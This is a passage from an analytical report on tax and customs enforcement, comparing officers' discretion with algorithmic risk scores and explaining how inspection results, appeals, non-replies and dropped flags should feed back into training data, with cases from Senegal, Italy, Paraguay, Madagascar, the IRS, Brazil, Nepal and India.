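The second Senegalese experiment was about how much tax a property owner should owe, rather than whom to audit. For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the same tax administration on the first digital property tax census in Dakar, the capital. Most of the census took place between 2021 and 2023. The tax depends on a property's annual rental value, and Dakar had almost no reliable records of rents or sales.

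The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods into two groups of 47. In the first group, officers judged each property's value themselves, after talking to the occupants where they could. In the second, officers recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence and the state of the walls, and a formula combined these with the location and the built area measured from satellite images. The officers did not see the resulting value. This second method is a hybrid, because people supply some of the information and a rule makes the decision. The researchers also calculated the values that a full rule would have produced in the second group without the officers' entries.

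Licensed real estate assessors hired for the study valued 2,289 properties to provide a benchmark for the three methods. The *tax base gap* is the absolute difference between the value on the tax roll and the assessor's value.

| Method | Reduction in tax base gap | Effective tax rate on the most valuable fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' discretion | – | 1.7% |
| Hybrid | 45% | 5.2% |
| Full rule | 56% | 6.6% |

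The full rule did better than the hybrid, which did better than discretion, but all three fell short of the 8.6% that the tax code implies for the most valuable properties. Under discretion the tax was also regressive, with an effective rate of 3.8% on the cheapest fifth of properties.

Only the comparison between the hybrid and discretion is a true experiment. The full rule's result is a simulation, though a more trustworthy one than most, because a building is worth the same whether or not an officer visits it. The version tested also used the assessors' counts of floors, which the satellite images did not show, but the main results held without them. The assessors' valuations were used both to build the formulas and to test them, a possible weakness, so Knebelmann and colleagues tested the formulas on properties they had kept out of the calibration. They also rebuilt the formulas from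 owners' and tenants' survey answers, and these versions were less accurate but still did better than the officers.

The hybrid did worse than a rule with less information because officers in the field entered some features wrongly, and these mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra detail. The detail did help when the researchers calibrated the formulas on features that the assessors had recorded, cutting the average error from 34.8% to 30.6%. An authority that tests a hybrid system on carefully prepared data will therefore tend to overrate it.

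Officers mostly erred through lack of knowledge, not dishonesty. When the researchers showed them photographs of properties, with no owner present and nothing to gain, they undervalued the expensive ones just as they had in the field. They also valued the same pictured property 31% lower when the description said the owner was retired. Which officer made the visit explained 34% of the variation in the tax base gap.

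Officers still had an advantage over the formula with the cheapest fifth of properties, which the formula was more likely to overvalue. Their accuracy came closest to the formula's when they met the owner or when the property was rented, which suggests they were using real local information. Knebelmann and colleagues recommend discretion for the cheapest fifth and the full rule for the rest if the government's main priority is to avoid overcharging the owners of cheap homes.

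#### Why the two experiments disagree

Both the officers and the formulas differed. The DGID's audit inspectors are highly skilled, whereas the 268 people who carried out the census were temporary staff with four days of training. The property formula was fitted to 4,916 professional valuations of a representative sample of buildings. Nobody had a comparable list of firms' true evasion, so the audit formula was based on international practice and the researchers' judgement about weights.

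The tasks also differ in ways that better data would not remove. Location and size explain most of a building's value, and its owner cannot easily hide either from a satellite, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to look compliant. A formula's valuation of a building can also go straight onto the tax roll, while a firm's risk score has no effect until an inspector acts on it. The property result is good evidence for replacing officers' estimates of measurable quantities with a rule, but much weaker evidence about who should choose audits.

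### Estimates from past audits

Most of the large gains cited for machine learning in audit selection come from simulations on past cases. The best known is *Refining public policies with machine learning*, in which Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used about 19 million tax returns from Italian sole proprietors and 257,701 audits. They trained random forests to predict how much evasion an audit would detect and how much of it the taxpayer would pay back, then simulated what would happen if the revenue agency replaced its least promising 10% of audits with more promising ones.

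Deciding which audits to drop is easier than deciding which to add, because the results of past audits are known. Removing the 10% with the lowest predictions would have lost only 3.1% of the evasion detected. For returns that were not audited, the results are unknown, a problem called selective labels. The researchers got around this because Italian law gives the agency five years to audit a return, and the agency audited some returns after passing them over in an earlier year. Since a return does not change while it waits, they took the late audits with the highest predictions as replacements and used the actual results.

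On this basis, detected evasion rises by as much as 39%, and evasion that taxpayers pay back by 29%. An earlier version by Battaglini and colleagues gave 38% for detected evasion, the figure that the International Growth Centre quotes. The gain depends heavily on the replacement audits. If the dropped tenth held 3.1% of the evasion and the total still rises by 39%, the new tenth must hold about 42% of the original total, so the average replacement would have to find over four times as much as an average audit.

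The simulated gain seems optimistic as a forecast. Officers had chosen all the replacement audits, only slightly later. An agency that adopted the model would have to find new cases among the many returns that no officer ever chose. The agency also collected the evaded tax found in those later audits, so some of the simulated gain comes from doing good audits sooner. Battaglini and colleagues argue that the agency would be unlikely to postpone its best cases on purpose, and they find that late audits turn out much like other audits. This supports the comparison, but it does not show how the model would perform on returns that officers never select.

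The researchers also give a more cautious estimate, which assumes the replacements are only average audits. Detected evasion then rises by 6.5% and recovered evasion by 7.4%. These figures are better for planning, but they still assume that officers would work the new cases as willingly as the old ones, which did not happen in Senegal. It may be safer to use such a model to question officers' weakest choices and let the officers find the replacements.

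A research summary from the EU Tax Observatory reports a similar contrast in Pakistan, where machine-learning selection yields net revenue of 285,000 rupees (about $2,800) per audit, while the country's actual programme lost 173,000 rupees per audit. This appears to compare a modelled programme with an actual one, so the same caution applies. The summary adds that choosing audits for their long-run deterrent effect works better than choosing them for immediate revenue. If so, an authority that judges officers and models only by the revenue from each audit is using the wrong measure.

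#### The source of the Paraguayan figure

The evidence that an algorithm raised the hit rate of Paraguay's customs inspections from 18% to 73% is not fully settled. The International Growth Centre article that reports these figures does not name the study behind them. The most likely source is a project that the centre funds and describes in *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning*, by Frederico Finan, Ernesto Dal Bó, Laura Schechter and Raúl Duarte. The project includes a randomised trial in Paraguay and was due to run from February 2025 to the end of September 2026. Another of the centre's articles, *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?*, calls the Paraguayan study "ongoing".

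The 73% is therefore best treated as an interim figure. It may well describe how the algorithm performs on shipments that inspectors had already opened, which is the usual way to test such a model before a trial. If so, it measures how well the algorithm ranks shipments, but not how inspectors will use the ranking. The trial can show this if it reports how many of the recommended inspections took place.

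The 18% also deserves some doubt, because it depends on inspectors finding and reporting fraud. In *Patronage Hierarchies, Corruption, and Tax Collection*, Duarte studied around 300,000 shipments that Paraguayan customs had inspected and identified officials who probably owed their jobs to political connections. When both the inspector and the head of the port were patronage appointments, inspectors detected less fraud and more often missed fraud that headquarters found later. They detected even less when the port was busy, perhaps because a heavy workload hides a lack of effort. Shipments handled by such pairs brought in about 11% less tax. Using an algorithm to select better shipments would not make these inspectors examine them more carefully.

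### Corruption as a reason to limit discretion

Duarte also found that the patronage pairs departed more often from the rule that shipments should be assigned to inspectors at random. That rule exists because a trader who can choose the inspector hardly needs to worry about the risk score. A corrupt official can gain as much from deciding who handles a case as from deciding which cases to open.

The clearest evidence comes from Madagascar's main port, where official rules also prescribe random assignment. *Corruption in Customs* detects manipulation by measuring how far actual assignments depart from chance. Suppose, for example, that ten inspectors share the work equally and an importer files 40 declarations. Each inspector should get about four, and chance would rarely give anyone more than eight or nine. If one inspector handles fifteen, somebody has probably interfered.

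In Madagascar, the customs declarations that departed from random assignment carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors who received them were less likely to judge them fraudulent and cleared them faster. This pattern is hard to explain without wrongdoing, because if managers were sending risky shipments to specialists, the specialists should have found more fraud. The scheme cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and a few inspectors accounted for most of the loss.

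When a third party took over assigning declarations, the change confirmed that the researchers' method had been detecting real manipulation. But officials and traders found a new way to manipulate the process, and systemic corruption returned. Removing one point of discretion had moved the corruption elsewhere, so an authority that automates assignment should keep testing whether the results look random. It should also monitor the steps before and after assignment, including who can cancel, reassign or reopen a case.

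Pakistan's customs service has gone further with anonymous or "faceless" assessment, which is meant to prevent officers from knowing whose declaration they are assessing. Its results are disputed, and evidence from elsewhere helps explain why such a reform could disappoint. Anonymity prevents a bargain between a trader and an officer only if neither can identify the other, and the description of an unusual cargo may be enough to identify the importer. Anonymity also removes information that an honest officer would use, such as a trader's habit of undervaluing a particular product. A risk score based on the trader's history can restore some of that information without revealing a name, as long as the history is accurate. The authority loses little by hiding the name if officers' local knowledge was poor, as in the Dakar census, but the loss could outweigh the corruption prevented if their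 knowledge was good, as among Senegal's audit inspectors.

### Conditions that favour officers or rules

How much discretion officers should have depends first on data quality, because a rule can use only the data it is given. Even plentiful data may not provide a useful signal. Mittra and colleagues cite a study of value-added tax in Uganda, in which buyers and sellers reported different amounts for the same trade in 79% of the monthly records compared. A rule that flagged every mismatch would flag most of them. Until the records improve, an officer who can tell a typing error from a false invoice will choose better. An officer's opinion adds little when a flag is close to proof, as it was in Ecuador. The tax authority there identified the clients of firms that existed only to sell fake invoices, and according to the International Growth Centre those clients paid back $20.6 million within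 three months.

Data coverage can vary within one country, and so can the division of work between the score and inspectors. The early Senegalese results suggest using the score for firms with customs or procurement records and leaving the others to inspectors. An authority can then move firms from the second group to the first as its data improve. Senegal set up a unit of six data scientists in 2015, partly to digitise paper returns and improve audit selection, so the balance between the two groups may have shifted since the experiment.

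Private knowledge is a reason to give officers discretion only if they have it. Most officers believe they do, and in Dakar many were wrong. The simplest check is to compare the results of officers' own choices with those of the score and of a random sample, counting the money as well as the hit rate. In US customs in the 1980s, inspectors had the higher hit rate, but the written criteria did better on major seizures. If officers pass the check, an authority can reserve places for cases they nominate and ask them to explain each choice in a sentence. The explanations may also contain facts that should be added to the model.

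Complex cases need discretion at a different point, when managers assign them to staff. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either a manager or an algorithm chose each analyst's cases. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts and the algorithm did not match cases to experience. Separately, suggesting a completion date raised the share finished on time by about 4 points. Suggested dates might be worth trying on unworked flags, since they require almost no resources.

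Managers' control over assignment made the Peruvian agency more productive, but interference with assignment in Madagascar allowed evasion to go unpunished. The choice between managerial and random assignment should depend on the risk of collusion. Where an officer's finding is worth a lot to the trader and few people will check it, random assignment is justified even if it lowers productivity somewhat. As a compromise, a manager can grade each case by difficulty and a computer can then draw at random among the officers qualified for that grade. The manager can still match hard cases to experienced staff but cannot steer a shipment to a particular inspector, unless the qualified group is very small.

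Stricter controls on dropping cases than on adding them, as US customs had in 1989, do little to prevent bribery if officers can leave cases unopened. Where inspectors choose well but neglect cases they did not choose, as in Senegal, the first step would be to require an explanation for every unopened case, before further limiting their discretion over selection.

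## Turning inspection results into training data

To learn from an audit, an authority has to link the result to the flag and the officer's decision on it, then return all three to the people who maintain the model. The IRS was mostly not doing this for its newer models when its inspector general, TIGTA, examined four of them in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The IRS trained these models on current tax returns and did not always use audit results to correct them. It also lacked an adequate process for checking whether they did better than the methods they replaced.

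### IRS models that learn without audit results

The four models are *unsupervised*, meaning they learn patterns from unlabeled data. DIF, the IRS's older scoring system, is supervised, because the IRS fits it to the results of research audits on a representative sample of returns.

For individuals and mid-sized corporations, the newer models estimate the amount on each line of a return from the other lines. A line gets a high risk score if the taxpayer's figure is far from the estimate. Suppose the plumber reports receipts of $80,000 and vehicle costs of $40,000. If the model estimates vehicle costs of $9,000 for a return like hers, the $31,000 gap gives that line a high risk score.

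| Model | What it does | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Individual classification | Picks the top three issues on returns already chosen by DIF score | Controlled pilot before launch, but no regular measurement since |
| Individual selection | Ranks individual returns (pilot only) | More tax per audit hour, but a higher no-change rate |
| Line Anomaly Recommender | Finds returns of corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million, for new examiners to audit | No separate record of audit results |
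| Large Partnership Compliance | Ranks the largest partnerships for review by experts | 33 of the first 36 closed cases ended in no change |

An unsupervised model can work on this year's returns before anyone has audited them, and it does not reproduce the habits of past examiners. Timing also makes it difficult to feed audit results back into a model. For tax year 2021, the first audits could start in October 2022 and the individual classification model ran for the last time in February 2023, so only audits that opened and closed between those dates could have informed it.

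An unusual return is not necessarily wrong. A plumber who drives long distances can get the same score as one who invents mileage, and a model can learn to tell them apart only from audit results. Results that arrive too late for this year's model can still improve next year's. TIGTA pointed out that the IRS already holds the necessary data, because examiners list each adjustment by issue and amount when they close a case. TIGTA suggested checking which of the model's recommended issues led to adjustments, which issues examiners added themselves and with what result, where the model and the examiners disagreed, and how these patterns changed from year to year.

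#### No-change rates

In March 2021, the IRS replaced an older scoring system with the corporate model, after tests on past cases suggested that the new model found more non-compliance. Under the older system, nearly 50% of audits closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 had ended in no change. The IRS kept no specific data on the audits that followed the switch, so nobody can say whether that rate fell. The officers who screen these returns do not see the model's scores, so their decisions are independent of it. With data on the audit results, the IRS could have checked whether the officers or the model predicted non-compliance more accurately.

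The early results for large partnerships look poor. The model analysed 282,884 returns for tax year 2021, and the IRS narrowed these to 1,617 very large partnerships, then to 150 for closer review and 82 for audit. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), 36 of the 82 cases had closed by the end of 2025, and 33 (92%) ended in no change. For all partnership audits, the no-change rate was 47% for tax year 2021, up from 44% for 2014.

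The 92% will probably fall, because IRS managers say audits with no change tend to close sooner. But even if every remaining audit found an error, 40% of the 82 would still have ended in no change. The comparison with 47% is also harsh, since very large partnerships are unusually difficult to audit. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023) found that more than 80% of audits of large partnerships (at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners) ended in no change for tax years 2010 to 2018. GAO thought the IRS might be choosing the wrong partnerships or might not know how to find the non-compliance in them. A no-change result is consistent with either explanation, so a model trained on it would treat well-hidden evasion as compliance.

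#### Recommendations and their status

In May 2025, TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine its models, combine several algorithms where appropriate, and set up a plan with suitable metrics to measure performance. The IRS agreed to all three, though its agreement to the first and third was subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. It said it already combined algorithms where appropriate. An undated TIGTA entry in the federal database of inspectors' reports lists all three as open.

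In 2023, GAO recommended that the IRS develop a formal process for using audit results to improve its partnership models. In February 2026, IRS officials told GAO that they were still assembling the data and aimed to update the models by the end of September. GAO listed the recommendation as open.

### Fewer audits and fewer labels

IRS officials warned GAO that staff cuts may leave the agency with too few audits to train or retrain its models. The research unit that builds many of the models also lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about 10% of its staff, between January and May 2025.

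The number of new IRS audits of individuals has already fallen by 30% in a year, according to TIGTA figures cited in CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. The number of IRS employees in examination and collection fell from 38,991 to 29,722, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026).

A 30% cut in audits would widen the margin of error on a hit rate by about 20%, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of audits. That hardly matters for common types of return, which have tens of thousands of audits. But in a small group with a hit rate of 50%, a cut from 60 audits to 42 would widen the margin from about 13 percentage points either way to about 15. The shortage is worst after a change in tax law, because audits of earlier years contain no examples of how people use the new rules. An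 unsupervised model can still train on the returns, but the IRS needs audit results to find out whether the model's flags are accurate.

Agencies also lose labels when nobody follows up a flag. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets did not reconcile. Of these, 163 did not reply and another 182 gave explanations that the IRS rejected. The IRS then decided not to audit any of these 345 partnerships, citing limited resources and the approaching legal deadline, so it had no audit results for their suspicious returns. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having two agents review the replies one after the other, which used up much of the available time.

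### Choosing what counts as a hit

When audits do take place, the authority has to decide which outcome to use as the label. Suppose an examiner finds an error on a plumber's return after ten months and adds $8,000 in tax. A year later, an appeals officer cuts the bill to $3,000. The plumber has paid $1,000 when the authority next retrains its model. The authority could label the return with the finding of an error, the $8,000 first assessed, the $3,000 owed after appeal or the $1,000 collected so far.

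| Label | Plumber's result | When it is known | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error found | Yes | At the end of the audit | Ignores the size of the error and depends on the examiner's skill |
| Tax assessed | $8,000 | At or soon after the end of the audit | Counts bills that may not survive an appeal |
| Tax upheld | $3,000 | After any appeal, often years later | Tests only the bills that taxpayers dispute |
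| Tax collected | $1,000 so far | Last, and sometimes never final | Depends on whether the taxpayer can pay |

The label *error found* is the quickest to assign and matches the hit rate that many authorities report. But it gives a $50 mistake the same weight as a $50,000 fraud, and it can include corrections that favour the taxpayer. GAO found that the average adjustment was minus $264,000 in audits of large partnerships that led to a change. Training a model to find changes would treat those audits as successes.

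*Tax assessed* records the size of the error, but overzealous examiners can inflate it. If one office routinely proposes too much tax, a model will learn to rate taxpayers in that office's area as riskier. The problem is largest where taxpayers can afford to dispute the assessment. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS closed 743 corporate audits in which the company had not agreed to the extra tax, according to Morgan Lewis. Training data that used the examiner's figure as of the closing date would include all these disputed amounts at full value.

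*Tax upheld* excludes bills that an appeal has shown to be wrong. However, a taxpayer who cannot afford an adviser may accept a wrong bill, which then counts as upheld. An authority should therefore record whether the taxpayer appealed as well as the final amount.

*Tax collected* is closest to what a finance ministry cares about, and it can differ greatly from the amounts examiners propose. IRS's *Compliance presence* reports $19.1 billion in additional tax recommended in field audits in fiscal year 2025, while CFO Brew reports audit revenue of $6.5 billion. The two figures cover different cases, so their ratio is not a collection rate. A model trained on collected tax would also give lower scores to evaders who have spent or hidden the money. A better approach is to predict evasion and payment separately, as Battaglini and colleagues did in Italy, and let managers decide how much weight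 to give each.

Tax upheld is probably the best single outcome to use for ranking returns, if appeals finish within a reasonable time. The authority should still store all four outcomes with their dates, and add new figures without overwriting old ones. Otherwise nobody can later reconstruct the data the model learned from.

Whichever label the authority chooses, training only on closed cases can bias a model if audits that find errors take longer to close. If 100 audits start on the same day, 50 might end in no change after one year and the other 50 find an error after two. After 18 months, every closed case would be a no-change case, and a model trained on those cases would classify all the taxpayers as compliant, although half of the 100 audits will end up finding an error. The authority can avoid this by grouping audits by start date and training on a group only after nearly all its cases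 have closed.

### People who do not reply

Letter audits create another problem, because an authority can record an error without examining any evidence. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 85% of US audits of individuals in 2023 took place by mail. It also cites a 2018 figure that 40% of recipients responded to neither the audit letters nor the formal notice that followed.

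Suppose a tax authority audits 100 people by letter. Forty never reply, so the authority assesses them by default, and 30 of the 60 who reply turn out to have made an error. The authority counts the default assessments and the confirmed errors as hits, which gives a hit rate of 70%, but it has confirmed errors for only 50% of the people who replied. The true error rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 40 who didn't reply made an error, to 70%, if all of them did.

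A model trained on the recorded results can misclassify a failure to reply as evasion. The table below, which uses invented figures, adds a second group whose members are more likely to reply but equally likely to have made an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 100 | 100 |
| No reply, assessed by default | 40 | 10 |
| Replied, error confirmed | 30 | 45 |
| Replied, return correct | 30 | 45 |
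| Recorded hit rate | 70% | 55% |
| Confirmed rate among repliers | 50% | 50% |

Group A looks riskier only because its members reply less. If the authority moved 100 audits from group B to group A, it would record 15 more hits but confirm 15 fewer errors.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found conditions that could lead to this at the IRS division that audits refundable tax credits, which can pay money to people who owe no tax. Most of those audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. When a taxpayer doesn't reply or sends too little evidence, the IRS usually withholds the refund and counts the audit as a "change". Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits chosen by the division's main selection system closed because the taxpayer didn't respond.

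These results could influence later audits in two ways. Planners use past results, including no-change and response rates, to decide how many audits of each type to carry out. A scoring model used from 2009 until 2024 was also trained on past audits to predict which returns would probably end in a "change". GAO concluded that the division could be disproportionately selecting people who were unlikely to reply, rather than people whose non-compliance an audit would confirm. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to reply, so such a bias could also widen racial differences in audit rates.

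GAO identified a risk but did not measure how many audits had shifted. The IRS had some evidence against the concern. Its earlier research did not suggest that many people who failed to reply were entitled to the credit, and the IRS estimated that default assessments overstated non-compliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. But the model that replaced the old one in 2024 may have the same weakness. Its no-change rate was lower in the pilot, which looks like an improvement, but a high share of the audits it selected ended by default.

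GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all audits, excluding all default cases, and excluding only cases in which the taxpayer never replied. The IRS agreed, but according to GAO, it had implemented only 2 of the 16 recommendations in that report and two related reports by December 2025. In the 100 invented audits, the rate is 30% overall but 50% excluding people who never replied. For training, the simplest protection is to give "no reply" its own label. The authority can then leave those cases out or test how much including them changes the model's ranking.

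### Why a dropped flag is not a "compliant" return

The rule against recording an unexamined return as correct also applies to training data. When an officer drops a flag without examining the return, the only new information is the officer's opinion. Labelling the return "compliant" treats that opinion the same as the result of a full audit.

Suppose officers drop 100 flagged returns, 30 of which contain errors. If the authority labels all 100 as compliant, the training data will contain 30 wrong labels, all for returns the model had correctly flagged. The retrained model will give similar returns lower scores, so officers will have fewer flags to drop and the override rate will fall. Managers may conclude that the model has become more accurate, when it has only learned to reproduce the officers' decisions.

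Upward overrides mostly avoid this problem because an audit follows, and this affects how much TIGTA's suggestions can achieve. If examiners keep adding an issue that the model missed, and it keeps leading to more tax, the IRS has good evidence for changing the model, but if they keep dropping an issue that the model recommended, the IRS knows only that they disagree. The closing form makes this worse because it lists adjustments, so an issue the examiner checked and found correct could look the same as one the examiner never opened.

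The IRS has started to use officers' opinions in its partnership model. TIGTA reported that the IRS planned to build feedback from the officers who screened the first set of returns into the next version. According to GAO, experts also reviewed a random sample of 51 returns that the model had rated as no risk. Such reviews can reveal a missing data source or a badly designed indicator, and they cost far less than auditing a large partnership. But they cannot prove that a return is correct, and the 33 no-change results show that experts can approve many returns for audit in which auditors then find nothing to change.

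A sound training file would record one of three outcomes for each return (error found, no error found after examination, or unknown) and have a separate field for the officer's opinion. If an officer drops a flag, the return stays "unknown" until someone examines it, perhaps as part of a random sample. The authority can still use the officer's reasons immediately. For example, if many officers drop flags because a bankruptcy warning is out of date, the authority can correct the warning without knowing whether those returns were accurate.

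### Brazil's customs system

Brazil's customs service has a working feedback loop in SISAM, a machine-learning system that scores every import declaration. *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Seleção Aduaneira por Aprendizado de Máquina* (Jambeiro Filho, 2015) describes its design. For each item in a shipment, SISAM estimates the probability of various errors, such as a wrong tariff code or a missing licence. It also estimates the correct entry and the tax at stake, so officers can see which checks are likely to be worthwhile.

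SISAM's training labels come from officers' routine checks, so officers do not have to fill in extra forms. When they find an error during clearance, the declaration is corrected and the database keeps both versions, which SISAM compares to learn what was wrong. By 2015, officers had checked about 15% of the declarations in the database.

Keeping both versions also lets the system learn from the mistakes importers make. *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies* (Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero, 2024) gives the example of rubber goods that importers describe as "plastic". SISAM links the correct rubber code to the original, inaccurate description. If the service had overwritten the description as well, the system would have learned only from corrected declarations and performed poorly on the ones importers actually submit.

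For years, when officers discovered a violation after the goods had left, they issued an infraction notice but nobody corrected the declaration, so the violation was missing from SISAM's training data. The service has now connected SISAM to the systems that hold these notices, along with expert reports and official rulings on tariff codes. It uses these records to make "virtual rectifications", which correct the copy used to train SISAM and leave the legal declaration unchanged. Tax authorities could similarly correct their training data when an appeal changes a result.

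#### Learning from each new case

SISAM is a Bayesian system, so it starts with an estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives. In a much simplified example, officers inspect 20 declarations of a product and find 2 wrong codes, an error rate of 10%. The next day they inspect 5 more and find 4 wrong codes, which raises the estimate to 6 in 25, or 24%. The system only has to add the new counts to the old ones, so it can update daily without reprocessing millions of earlier declarations. A fraud discovered at one port can therefore quickly raise the risk score of similar shipments elsewhere.

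SISAM also uses uninspected declarations, but only to learn what is typical. It might detect, for instance, that a furniture company has started to import medicines. However, if an importer has used the same wrong code 200 times without an inspection, a simple model would treat the 201st use as normal. To prevent this, SISAM excludes an importer's own uninspected declarations when it assesses that importer, and relies on the importer's inspected declarations and the records of other importers. This should work well against a single evader, but probably less well if most of an industry uses the same wrong code.

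Jambeiro Filho observed that importers caught making an error tend to stop making it but may continue to make others. A model that just adds the importer's risk to the product's risk would keep flagging the error the importer has stopped making. Officers would quickly notice this and lose confidence in the system. SISAM therefore uses the combination of importer and product, as well as each separately.

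Officers review all of SISAM's decisions. According to Jambeiro Filho, they received the system much better once it explained its flags in ordinary language. The explanations also help the feedback loop, since an officer who understands the suspected error can check that point and either correct it or confirm the entry.

#### Weaknesses in the Brazilian labels

Since 2006, officers inspecting a declaration in Brazil have had to check only the part that caused its selection. An entry that stays the same after an inspection may therefore be correct, or the officer may never have looked at it. If SISAM treats both as correct, the result is a smaller version of the dropped-flag problem. A record of which entries the officer checked would solve this, but it would require the extra form-filling that the designers wanted to avoid.

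Bad records can also stay in the system for a long time. The customs service tested a related tool, which suggests tariff codes to importers, on ten difficult products. The tool failed completely on one of them, and the developers traced the failure to "garbage" in SISAM's knowledge base.

The evidence that SISAM improves enforcement comes from the people who built and run it. Jambeiro Filho reports gains, based partly on comparing SISAM's predictions with the results for 665,000 items that officers had already checked. The test is large but covers only goods that someone had chosen to inspect. Brazil is a good example of how to return inspection results to a model, but the evidence of how much tax this brings in is weaker.

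### Nepal's customs system

Nepal has built a simpler feedback loop. *Nepal Customs launches new automated risk analysis system* (Ansari, 2026) describes a machine-learning module that scores declarations and sends recommendations to officers through their existing software. It runs in six large customs offices that handle nearly 90% of commercial consignments. The customs service uses the results of inspections and later audits to update the risk parameters, such as the weight given to a product's country of origin.

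Brazil's system learns directly from each corrected declaration, while Nepal's seems to rely more on staff to study the results and adjust the settings. Nepal's approach may suit a smaller administration, because staff can reject an obviously bad result before it affects the scores. But it is slower, and it requires staff to have time for the work.

Ansari reports that the system found misclassification in 0.02% of declarations for one targeted product and that Nepal collected about 3.74% more revenue from those items. Two declarations in 10,000 would have to be very large to raise revenue that much on their own. Some of the gain may have come from importers who declared more accurately once they knew customs was watching, and Ansari reports more compliant declarations over three months. But without a comparison to a similar product that customs did not target, it is hard to separate the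 system's effect from ordinary changes in trade.

### Accurate flags without more enforcement in India

A trial in an Indian state shows that even a model with accurate labels may not change what an authority achieves. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024, *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*) trained a model on several years of tax returns to find firms that existed only on paper. People use such firms to evade tax, as a second version of the study notes (Mahajan, Mittal and colleagues, 2024, *Using Machine Learning to Catch Bogus Firms*). Officials then visited firms that the model had flagged. These visits give fairly accurate labels, because an inspector at the registered address can usually see whether a business operates there.

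The researchers randomly withheld some of the flagged firms from inspection. Inspecting the others did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax compared with the withheld group, even though the model was accurate both in tests on past data and in the field. Most enforcement agencies would have called the model a success because of that accuracy.

The withheld group matters because the tax department had other ways of catching bogus firms. In an invented example, officials inspect 100 flagged firms and cancel 50, while the department cancels 45 of 100 withheld firms through its ordinary work. The inspections have then added only about 5 cancellations, although the model appears to have 50 successes. A result that is not statistically significant means that the inspections produced no clear benefit, but it does not prove that they had no effect.

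Barwahwala and colleagues attribute the result to selection bias and institutional friction. Selection bias can arise when a model learns from firms that the department has already caught. The model could score well in every test but add little, because it may find similar firms that the department would have caught anyway and miss those that the department's usual methods overlook.

Institutional friction is the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing administrative systems. Finding that a firm is bogus brings in no money until an official cancels its registration and pursues whoever used its invoices. If this takes too long, the firm can stop trading and its owners can register another. Brazil reduced this friction by showing SISAM's results in software that officers already used, but still needed years to connect the system to its infraction notices.

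Given the Indian result, an authority that wants to learn from its inspections should record what happened after the inspector's finding, including the date of any cancellation and the amount recovered. It should also record whether another unit was already investigating the firm when the model flagged it. If half the model's correct flags concern firms already under investigation, retraining it to find more firms like them will improve its measured accuracy without catching many more evaders.

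## Keeping the model from learning only from its own selections

When a model helps choose the cases it learns from, its early mistakes affect the data that might have corrected them. Exploration can break this feedback loop, but it costs revenue and burdens people who have done nothing wrong, so the number of exploratory cases and the way an authority picks them both matter.

### What inspected cases reveal about the rest

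Take again the invented 10,000 returns, of which 1,000 are non-compliant. Officers audit the 500 flagged returns and find errors in 60% of them, while the rate for all returns is 10%:

10% = (5% audited × 60%) + (95% not audited × 7.4%)

The authority knows every number on the right except the 7.4%. From its own audits, it can tell only that the overall rate is between 3% (if the other 9,500 returns are all correct) and 98% (if they are all wrong).

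Selective labels can also bias a model's predictions for the types of return that officers do audit. Suppose officers audit only those restaurants that report low sales but have a queue outside, and nine audits in ten find evasion. If the training data include the type of business but not the queue, the model will predict that nearly all restaurants evade tax.

Counting unaudited cases as compliant creates the opposite error. *Who's bogus?* (2018), a study of value-added tax in Delhi, therefore treats the status of firms that officials have not caught as unknown. Brazil's SISAM similarly ignores an importer's own uninspected declarations.

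#### Weighting by the chance of selection

If the authority knows each return's chance of an audit, it can correct for unequal selection by dividing each result by that chance. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In the invented example below, high-scoring returns each have a 50% chance of an audit and the others a 5% chance.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
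| Returns | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Audits | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Errors found | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Weight of each error | 1 ÷ 0.50 = 2 | 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 | |
| Estimated errors | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The hit rate among audited returns is 30% (42 of 140), but the estimated error rate among all returns is 12% (120 of 1,000). The method works because an incorrect return with a selection probability of *p* adds 1/*p* to the estimated number of incorrect returns if officers audit it and 0 if they don't, so it adds exactly 1 on average.

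The method fails when the probability is zero, because such a return can never add to the estimate. If the authority stopped auditing low-scoring returns, its estimate would fall to 80 errors, and its data would not reveal the missing 40. Very small probabilities also make the estimate depend heavily on luck, since a single error found at a probability of 0.1% counts as 1,000. The authority also has to record each probability when it makes the selection, because it usually cannot work them out later.

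### Two sectors with the same fraud rate

Suppose customs can inspect 1,000 shipments a month from two sectors, A and B. The true fraud rate is 10% in both, but the model initially estimates 12% for A and 8% for B.

If every inspection goes to the sector with the higher estimate, all 1,000 go to A. About 100 of them find fraud each month, and the estimate for A settles at 10%. That is still above the 8% estimate for B, so B is never inspected and its estimate never changes. The model could retrain every month on accurate results without correcting its mistake.

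The two starting errors were the same size, but inspections corrected only the overestimate, because an underestimate makes inspections less likely. The errors that last in such a system are therefore mostly underestimates of risk, and traders who notice one have a reason to exploit it.

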